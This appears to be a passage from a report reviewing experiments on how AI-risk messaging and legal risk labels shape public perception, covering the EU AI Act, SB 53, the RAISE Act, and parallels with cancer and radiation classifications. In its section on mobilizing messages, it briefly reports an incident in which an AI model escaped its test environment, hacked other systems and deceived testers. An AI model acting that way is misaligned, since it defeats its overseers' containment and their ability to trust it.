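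Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Three groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

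The researchers registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments before collecting data. Even if headlines had no effect, an average of about 3.5 of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance (69 × 0.05), so the researchers report p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

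| What people rated after seeing existential-risk headlines | Experiment and scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
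| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. This is a small effect, 7% of the scale's range. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms would be negative, but only one of the seven is.

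That exception comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. In the third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher. That estimate and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. If the two experiments' estimates are about equally precise, their average is a fall of roughly 0.15 points, give or take 0.2. Reading about extinction may make present harms seem slightly less serious, but any such effect is very small on a ten-point scale.

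The result is limited evidence of how probable people think these outcomes are, because the capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Someone who is nearly sure that AI won't kill everyone can still be sure that it could. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the clearest effect is still on the question that combines likelihood with capability. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from just spending a minute thinking about AI.

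Participants could also rate one risk higher without rating another lower. Editors and legislators can't always give one risk more attention without giving another less, because front-page space and committee time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

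Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. An official warning about catastrophe will therefore probably reach people who already worry more about immediate harms, and the experiments suggest that they will keep worrying about them.

### Full articles and political statements

Very short messages about AI risk seem to have little effect. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) paired an image with a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who saw it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no such message.

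Longer texts have moved people further. In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and another read one of similar length on how AI would harm those areas. On a seven-point scale, the article about harms lowered people's ratings of AI's future impact by 0.80 points, or 13% of the scale, and the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The article about harms also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the article about benefits didn't detectably change support for regulation.

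These effects are probably overstated, because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The final analysis included 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about harms. If the three groups started out the same size, roughly a third of those given an article dropped out. The readers who remained may have differed from the control group in their views of AI, and they were more attentive than most people who come across a news story. The article about harms also covered several dangers, including surveillance and unfeeling robots, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's minds.

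In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used the texts closest in form to official statements. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some respondents read a fictitious three-paragraph political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, which ended by promising policies. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, while the optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

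| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement changed that share more than twice as much as the optimistic one did. Similarly, in the *Science Communication* experiment, the article about harms had twice the effect of the article about benefits. Both experiments suggest that bad news about AI changes opinion more than good news does. However, the optimistic statement had a large effect on one outcome, raising the share of people who gave pro-market arguments by 8.3 points.

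The balanced statement is the most relevant to official warnings because lawmakers often describe benefits and dangers together, as California's legislature did in its 2025 AI law. Battiston and colleagues found that this statement made people want intervention almost as often as the pessimistic one did, perhaps partly because it promised policies. The statements concerned jobs, so the result may not apply to warnings about biological weapons or loss of control.

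The Doomsday packet in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* is the most alarming text in these studies. It contained excerpts from three published articles, one of which suggested that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers analyzed the answers of 97 people who read it, all Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. They reported Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of a change means the data are ten times as likely if opinions changed as if they did not.

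After reading, people saw AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and were less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). These Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence is that opinions changed, not how much they changed. The evidence was inconclusive on whether opinions changed about humans losing control of AI. It favored no change for some outcomes, including how much responsibility developers bear for harm and a combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers.

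The result on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. On that topic and on loss of control, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and every participant got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to draw gloomier answers, opinion would appear to shift even among people who had read nothing. A comparison with another group would remove this problem, but the researchers compared Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The question about AI's overall effect on society was the same both times, so that finding is more reliable.

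### Tone, vividness and human-like wording

The study's other 718 participants read the packets that tested human-like wording. These were neutral explanations of large language models or recommendation systems, each seven or eight pages long. In one passage, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Both versions gave the same facts.

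When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, several outcomes were inconclusive, so small effects remain possible. The researchers also tested the wording only in neutral texts, such as an explanation of how Netflix picks films. Human-like words may matter more when they describe something alarming, as when a company reports that its model "schemed" or "lied" to testers.

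In an Oxford master's dissertation, Roniger varied the tone of the warning. Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

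The fearful article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 2% of the control group rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no statistically significant differences among them.

Roniger's experiment can't separate the emotional effect of the hopeful article from the effect of the information in it. The hopeful article included information that the fearful one left out, and it is reasonable to rate a danger lower if people are working on it and have some prospect of success. Roniger also wrote all the articles and used only one for each tone, so some other difference between them could explain the results. The dissertation tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and Roniger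 advises caution in interpreting it. The ratings also can't show whether fear leads people to rate the danger higher than the evidence justifies.

The evidence that vividness matters is better. For *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about dangers such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and AI-designed chemical weapons. For each danger, one version followed a single victim and another described the scale of the problem with statistics. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story. All the stories increased concern, and those about a single victim increased it significantly more. The most compelling was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, the only story that described a hypothetical future event instead of drawing on a real news report.

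People responded more strongly to the victim stories than to the statistics, although the statistics told them more about how common the problem is. Ward and colleagues make no judgment about whether greater concern is good. They measured only concern, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stories made people's beliefs less accurate. Officials who write warnings still have reason to be careful, because a vivid example can make a warning more alarming without adding to the evidence for it.

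In these experiments, a message's subject has generally mattered more than its style. Replacing neutral explanations with articles about catastrophe changed opinion, while replacing "think" with "mechanisms" did not. All three of Roniger's articles raised perceived risk, despite their very different tones. But the victim stories show that style alone can have an effect.

### Studies that asked for a probability

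Only a few studies asked people for a percentage, and most of those had no control group. The earliest is by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, who ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read or watched a real news item about the danger, and then estimated it again. According to the Observatory's *Paper summary* of the study, the mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. A follow-up on later news items, *AI x-risk in the news*, found increases of about 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the item.

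Everyone in these surveys saw a warning, so there is no way to tell how much estimates would have changed without one. People who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone can easily guess what the survey is about, and some may raise their estimates because they think the researchers expect it. A few people who jump from 5% to 90% can also raise the mean a lot.

AI Impacts found a much smaller change, with estimates rising by about 1.3 percentage points on average after people read one short argument for AI risk. Even that may be mostly noise, since a control text about music got similar responses. The arguments may have had less effect than the news items because they were shorter and less dramatic, or because no well-known figure was making them.

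The poll also hints at what happens when people hear both sides. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. The rounds polled different people, and 40 is a small sample, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously. In ordinary life, a warning from an agency or a company soon attracts rebuttals, so an experiment that shows only the warning may overstate its eventual effect.

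The most recent study to collect probability estimates is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, on a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand. Soares and Kestin also wrote the survey paper. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

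Respondents estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment by choosing a range. The median answer rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which is a rise from 50% to 70% if measured by the midpoints. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Soares and Kestin report that this result is 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting model as under one in which movement up and down is equally common. The imbalance is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show whether people were persuaded by the arguments, influenced by others in the room, or trying to give the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

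People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. The two groups started with similar estimates and ended further apart. Newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot weak points in the argument. Only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to show that the talk made experts less worried.

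These experiments do not show that people's estimates became more accurate. Before seeing the news items, the Observatory's participants had a mean estimate of 13.5%, close to the mean of 14.4% that AI researchers gave for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Afterward, the participants' mean was about 6 points above the researchers', even though the researchers' question covered a broader set of outcomes. The Harvard audience's estimates were already far above the researchers' mean of 16.2% on a similar question, and the talk raised them further. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should raise estimates.

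Whether these shifts are errors depends on how accurate the benchmark is. Experts underestimated AI progress in 2022, and if they also underestimate the danger, the readers may have moved closer to the truth. But if the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is accurate, both groups' estimates were already much too high before they read or heard anything.

### Messages that make people want to act

Some researchers test messages to find out which warnings mobilize people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, compared 18 short messages in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers say they want to mobilize the public in favor of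 policies that reduce AI risk.

One study compared 18 messages using maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, meaning the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Each respondent did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times. Messages scored high if people often picked them as most compelling and rarely as least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The theme mattered more than the phrasing, which fits the results of the experiments on style.

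MaxDiff is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them works. If a message about jobs led 40% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction led 30% to sign, the extinction message could come last even though both were very effective. One of the 18 messages would also come first even if all of them were useless. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", which goes further than a ranking can support. The test also has no bearing on the accuracy of risk estimates, because participants didn't make any. People may care more about jobs simply because they could lose theirs this year.

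People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. Battiston and colleagues let respondents choose a Change.org petition during the survey and follow a link to sign it at the end. Nearly 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. The political statements reduced willingness to sign overall, even though they changed people's policy views. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by about 3 percentage points.

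A different kind of test suggests why messages about existential risk score so badly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that used dials to register their reactions to a script about AI. In July, the script cited warnings from people who run AI companies to justify concern about catastrophe, and it fell short, particularly with conservatives. Before the August sessions, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

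This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores and the August groups heard a script with other changes too. For example, the script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Still, unlike the vivid stories, a real incident in which an AI system breaks out of a test environment gives people a reason to think that the more serious version is possible, so a reader who raises their estimate after learning about it may be responding correctly. How much they should raise it depends on how common such incidents are, and people can't learn that from a single case.

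### One session, a few minutes later

All of these studies are limited because they measured opinion soon after people read or heard the message. Georgiadis did not check how long the effect lasted, and neither Hoes and Gilardi nor the *Science Communication* researchers report asking the same people again weeks later. The small shifts could fade within days, or they could add up if people hear the same warning every week. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* raises the possibility that human-like wording matters after years of exposure even if one reading makes no difference.

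The participants also read more carefully than the public does. That study tested reading comprehension and excluded 85 of its 900 responses because the respondents got fewer than seven of nine questions right. Several studies recruited from Prolific. A reader of the Observatory's summary warned that Prolific users are more liberal and educated than the public, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

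The largest experiments are also getting old. Hoes and Gilardi, Battiston and colleagues, and the *Science Communication* study all used data collected in 2024. AI has become much more capable since then, and far more people have heard that its developers consider it dangerous. If people new to the subject change their estimates most, as they did at Harvard, the same headlines might now have less effect. They might instead have more, because incidents have made the warnings more believable. Nobody has repeated the experiments to test this.

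| Study | What people read or heard | What researchers compared it with | What they asked about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rewritten news headlines | Group that saw no headlines | Ratings from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 |
| *Science Communication* experiment | Mock news article | Group that read only a definition | Ratings from 1 to 7 |
| Battiston and colleagues | Fictitious political statement | Control group | Whether politicians should intervene |
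| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Doomsday) | Published articles | Readers' own earlier answers | Agreement with statements, and ratings |
| Roniger | Articles in three tones | Control group | Ratings from 1 to 7, and likelihood |
| Ward and colleagues | Short stories | The other version of the story | Level of concern |
| *Paper summary* | Real news items | Readers' own earlier answers | Percentage chance |
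| AI Impacts | Short arguments | Own earlier answers, and a control text | Percentage chance |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Talk and discussion | Own earlier answers | Percentage ranges |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short messages | Other messages | Nothing, only which message would prompt action |

Most of the studies with the best comparison groups asked for ratings, and most of the studies that asked for percentages had no comparison group. Ratings can show whether a warning raised or lowered people's estimates of the risk, but not whether those estimates ended up too high or too low, because a 6 out of 10 might mean 60% to one person and 1 in 1,000 to another.

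The texts used in these experiments also make it hard to apply the results to official warnings. Participants read headlines, stories, mock articles and invented speeches. Official documents are usually drier, because they define terms, state how confident their authors are and assign duties. Readers also know who published them. An agency's statement that a danger is "low" or "cannot be ruled out" might affect people less than an article about robots because it is dull, or more because it comes from an agency. The AI experiments don't show which is true, so evidence on how people read legal and official language has to come partly from other fields.

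## Does a law that calls AI "high-risk" or "catastrophic" change how dangerous people think it is?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this directly by having people rate the same AI system with and without a statute's label. Researchers have instead tested certification marks, single adjectives such as "trustworthy", and news about AI regulation. Research on cancer hazards and mobile phone radiation provides some indirect evidence. How much these findings apply to legal labels depends on what those labels mean.

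### How the EU sorts AI systems

Under the EU's AI Act, the category of an AI system depends mostly on lists of uses. For *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026), lawyers on the research team classified 48 systems this way, without having to estimate a probability at any step. They first checked whether the Act bans the use outright. If not, they classified the system as high-risk if it was part of a product that EU safety law already subjects to outside inspection, or if its use appeared in an annex of critical areas such as education, employment and policing. They counted everything else as minimal risk.

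The Act also imposes transparency duties whether or not a system is high-risk, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

| Category | Example | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Inferring students' emotions in class | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk system | Grading students' exams | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight |
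| Transparency duties | A chatbot that people could mistake for a person | Tell people they are dealing with AI |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents |
| Minimal risk | Summarizing books | None, though the Act encourages voluntary standards |

Lawmakers wrote the lists with danger in mind, but the lists are only a rough guide to it. A company can keep its system out of the high-risk category by judging that it poses no significant risk, even if the annex lists its use. Lima and colleagues point out that no similar process adds dangerous systems to the category. If a dangerous system's use is not listed, the system stays in the lowest category unless officials amend the list.

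It is also hard to tell from the categories which safeguards are in place today. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into products start on August 2, 2028. The Act already lists hiring software as high-risk, but the companies that make it don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The amendment also bans AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse. These bans start on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

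### How California and New York define catastrophe

California's SB 53 classifies AI risks by the size of the harm, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, the most advanced developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

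New York at first used the term "critical harm." Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists the threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law.

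An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set a threshold of more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lowering the threshold to 50 widened the set of events that the law covers, but it did not mean that legislators thought an AI disaster had become more likely.

Severity alone does not make a risk "catastrophic" under the legal definition. The definition excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, so a military AI accident that killed thousands could fall outside it. It also excludes information that is already public and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

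The laws also differ in which models they cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, while Davis Wright Tremaine gives the threshold in both American laws as 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall below the threshold in California. Models that the law doesn't cover aren't necessarily safe. California lawmakers wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

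None of these definitions includes a probability, and the events they cover differ widely in likelihood. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage was far more likely than one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A reader could reasonably call either one "catastrophic".

### Two opposite inferences

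A person who learns that the law regulates a kind of AI might infer that it is dangerous, since lawmakers rarely write rules for harmless things. They might instead infer that the rules have made it safe. Each inference is partly reasonable, and a person can draw both at once.

Suppose a job applicant believes that hiring software treats 10% of applicants unfairly, then learns that the EU calls it high-risk. The applicant concludes that the figure would be 16% without rules, but expects the rules to prevent half of the unfair decisions. The applicant's estimate falls to 8%, even though the label made the software itself seem more dangerous. An applicant who expects the rules to prevent only a tenth of the unfair decisions would estimate 14.4%.

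In a survey that asked only "How dangerous is this system?", one applicant would appear reassured and the other alarmed, although both had learned the same thing from the label. To separate the inferences, researchers could ask people to estimate the chance of harm if the company ignored the rules, if it followed them, and as things stand. They could also randomly assign people to read about the system alone, with its legal category, with its legal duties, or with both. If the category alone raised estimates and the duties alone lowered them, people would be drawing both inferences.

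Whether a law should reassure people depends on what it requires. California's mainly requires disclosure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft set no standards for safety plans and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Someone who assumed that the state had checked the models and found them safe would be overestimating what the law does.

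Surveys suggest that people expect regulation to reassure them. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that 7 in 10 people in a 2025 British survey said laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI. However, people do not always predict their own reactions well, and their answers may express a wish for regulation more than a forecast. The effect should also depend on trust in the regulator. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI and 34% did not. About seven in ten trusted it in Germany and the Netherlands, compared with about four in ten in Greece and Italy. Opinion in the United States was split, 43% to 40%.

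### What people think before they see a label

Lima and colleagues tested whether the public already ranks AI systems the way the Act does. They analyzed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Everyone read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk", and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check. Each participant then read one-sentence descriptions of four systems, chosen at random from the 48, without seeing their legal categories. They rated the risk each system posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, equality and democracy, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk).

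People rated nearly everything as moderately risky. Average ratings across all systems ranged from 2.57 for risk to the environment to 3.76 for risk to personal data. Participants rated prohibited systems as riskier than minimal-risk ones on most of the 13 measures, but the largest gap was only 0.67 points. On most measures, ratings of prohibited and high-risk systems did not differ significantly. Even for systems that the Act bans, most people wanted some form of regulation other than a ban.

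Lima and colleagues suggest that if the public shared the lawmakers' view, ratings would be around 6 for prohibited systems, 3 to 5 for high-risk ones and 0 to 2 for minimal-risk ones. The Act contains no such numbers, so this scale is the researchers' own translation. If it is roughly right, the label "high-risk" may change little, because people already give such systems middling scores. "Prohibited" could raise estimates more, and "minimal risk" could lower them more. The short descriptions may also have inflated the ratings of harmless systems, because a person who reads only that an AI replies to emails without human intervention can imagine it going badly wrong.

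### Certification marks, adjectives and disclosures

Labels that call an AI system trustworthy increase trust in it. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with fictional AI systems, mainly one called MyJob that decides whether a job applicant gets an interview. Some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" mark with an explanation of its meaning. A detailed version also listed seven requirements from an EU expert group.

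| Experiment | Participants | Effect on trust in the system's competence | Effect on intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple mark | 128 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Second, simple mark | 232 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Second, detailed mark | 232 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Third, detailed mark | 846 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

All the effects are in points on seven-point scales. The 232 people in the second experiment include a group that saw no mark. The smaller effects in the third experiment are probably the best guide, because its participants resembled the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, while the researchers recruited participants in the other experiments through social media and direct messages. Even these smaller effects may be too large, because the descriptions of systems without the mark stated that they had not received one, which could make people suspicious.

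The mark raised trust about as much for a hiring system as for one that recommends music, although participants agreed that much more was at stake in hiring. After seeing a system with the mark, people rated the competence of a system without it 0.3 points lower than people who had seen no mark did.

That side effect matters for the AI Act, which requires the CE mark, Europe's sign that a product meets EU rules, on high-risk systems but not on minimal-risk ones. If people react as they did in the experiment, a book summarizer without the mark could seem less trustworthy than an exam grader with it, although the law classifies the grader as riskier. The parallel isn't exact, because participants learned that a specialized foundation had approved the system after an expert review, whereas "high-risk" is a warning. De Almeida and colleagues also measured trust and willingness to use the system,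 not estimates of harm.

A graded label can lower trust as well as raise it. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) tested labels that rate a product's data security and privacy. People trusted products with good grades most, products with poor grades least, and unlabeled products somewhere in between. This suggests that people respond to a label's content, not just to the presence of an official-looking label.

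Swapping one approving word for another has much less effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025), 478 people received a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", followed by three scenes in which AI helped a driver plan, park or steer. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings for how much blame the AI deserved when things went wrong (3.50 and 3.52 on a five-point scale) and how confident they would feel driving with it (3.42 and 3.50).

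Two of eight further questions about car AI showed a difference. People who read "trustworthy" were more likely to think that the AI would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048) and that it cared about their well-being (p = 0.003). The first difference is weak evidence, because eight tests will produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about a third of the time (1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34). The second is stronger but not surprising, because participants had read in the definition that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms". Dorsch and Deroy had no group without a label and did not ask about danger, so we can't tell from their experiment whether either word reassured people.

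Disclosure duties raise a related problem. The German science news service idw describes a study of labels on AI-generated images, the sort of notice that transparency rules require. The labels reduced belief in false posts that came with AI images. But people also treated the label, which means only that AI made the picture, as a sign of whether the story was true, so they believed false posts without one more readily and doubted true posts that had one.

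### News of regulation and business managers

One experiment used real laws and proposals. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed more than a thousand American managers. Some read about a regulation, such as the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large firms assess their own AI systems. The comparison group read about bias, safety and privacy concerns but not regulation, so the experiment could separate the effect of reading about a law from the effect of being reminded of the problems.

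Managers who read about the general AI law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. Every group that read about regulation also rated safety and accidents as more important than the comparison group did. The managers may have inferred that AI must be dangerous because it is regulated. A simpler possible explanation is that they expected compliance to be costly and accidents to bring lawsuits. A manager can think that safety matters more without thinking that an accident is more likely. Ordinary citizens don't pay compliance costs, so news of a law might affect them less, or for different reasons.

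### Cancer hazard classes

The closest parallel to a legal risk category may be the list kept by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. IARC sorts substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, from Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans") through 2A ("probably") and 2B ("possibly") to Group 3 ("not classifiable"). These are hazard classes, so they don't show how much cancer something causes.

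In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking, and headlines ranked bacon alongside cigarettes. IARC estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. For someone with a 5% lifetime chance of the disease, that is a rise to 5.9%. Smoking multiplies the chance of lung cancer many times over. The headlines show that journalists confused the strength of the evidence with the size of the risk, but they don't show how many readers overestimated the danger of bacon.

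Like the members of an IARC class, the AI systems in the EU's high-risk category shouldn't be assumed to be equally dangerous. The category covers systems that grade exams and systems that help the police predict who will become a crime victim, and these can differ in danger as much as bacon and cigarettes do. But European lawmakers did consider the likelihood and severity of harm when they wrote their lists. So it is generally sensible to think that a high-risk system is more dangerous than a minimal-risk one, while an IARC class alone can't show that one carcinogen is more dangerous than another.

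### Precautions against mobile phone radiation

In 2011, IARC classified the radio waves from mobile phones as possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B). Governments had already adopted precautions against them, although scientists had not established any health risk. Psychologists could therefore test quite directly whether people infer that something is dangerous because it is regulated.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, ran two experiments with students and employees of the University of Innsbruck. In the first, 246 people read that the international radiation protection commission considered existing exposure limits adequate. Some read nothing about precautions, and the others read about one of three: keeping exposure from phones as low as possible, keeping phone masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits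 ten times stricter in places where people spend a long time. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how threatened they felt.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not (p = 0.009), and which precaution they read about made little difference. The effect was small, as the reported test statistic implies that the precaution texts explained about 5% of the variation in ratings. Half of the participants also read a sentence about scientific uncertainty, which had no detectable effect even though uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions. People seem to have responded more to the authorities' actions than to the scientific uncertainty.

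In the second experiment, 84 people read the same basic text, and half also read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. The added information did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health (p = 0.021). If people had inferred that regulation made the masts safe, their trust would be expected to rise.

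A much larger study found less alarm. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,169 people in Germany and Greece to read one of three texts, all attributed to a national radiation protection agency. The first gave basic information, the second added tips for reducing exposure to radiation from one's own phone, and the third also explained the difference between precaution and prevention. The tips raised people's ratings of the risk to someone who takes no precautions, but not to someone who follows the advice. They also did not make people more worried or lower trust in the agency. The explanation of precaution did not help, and people who read it rated the risk higher than those who read the basic text.

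The large study does not overturn the earlier ones, because it tested a different kind of precaution. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues distinguish advice that people can follow themselves from measures that institutions take, such as stricter limits. They cite an earlier meta-analysis which found that precautionary messages raise perceived risk, often in studies with brief texts or institutional measures. An AI law is an institutional measure: people can hold a phone further from their head, but a job applicant can't do much about the software an employer uses. The older, more alarming results are therefore more relevant to AI laws, although they come from small groups of mostly young Austrians more than twenty years ago.

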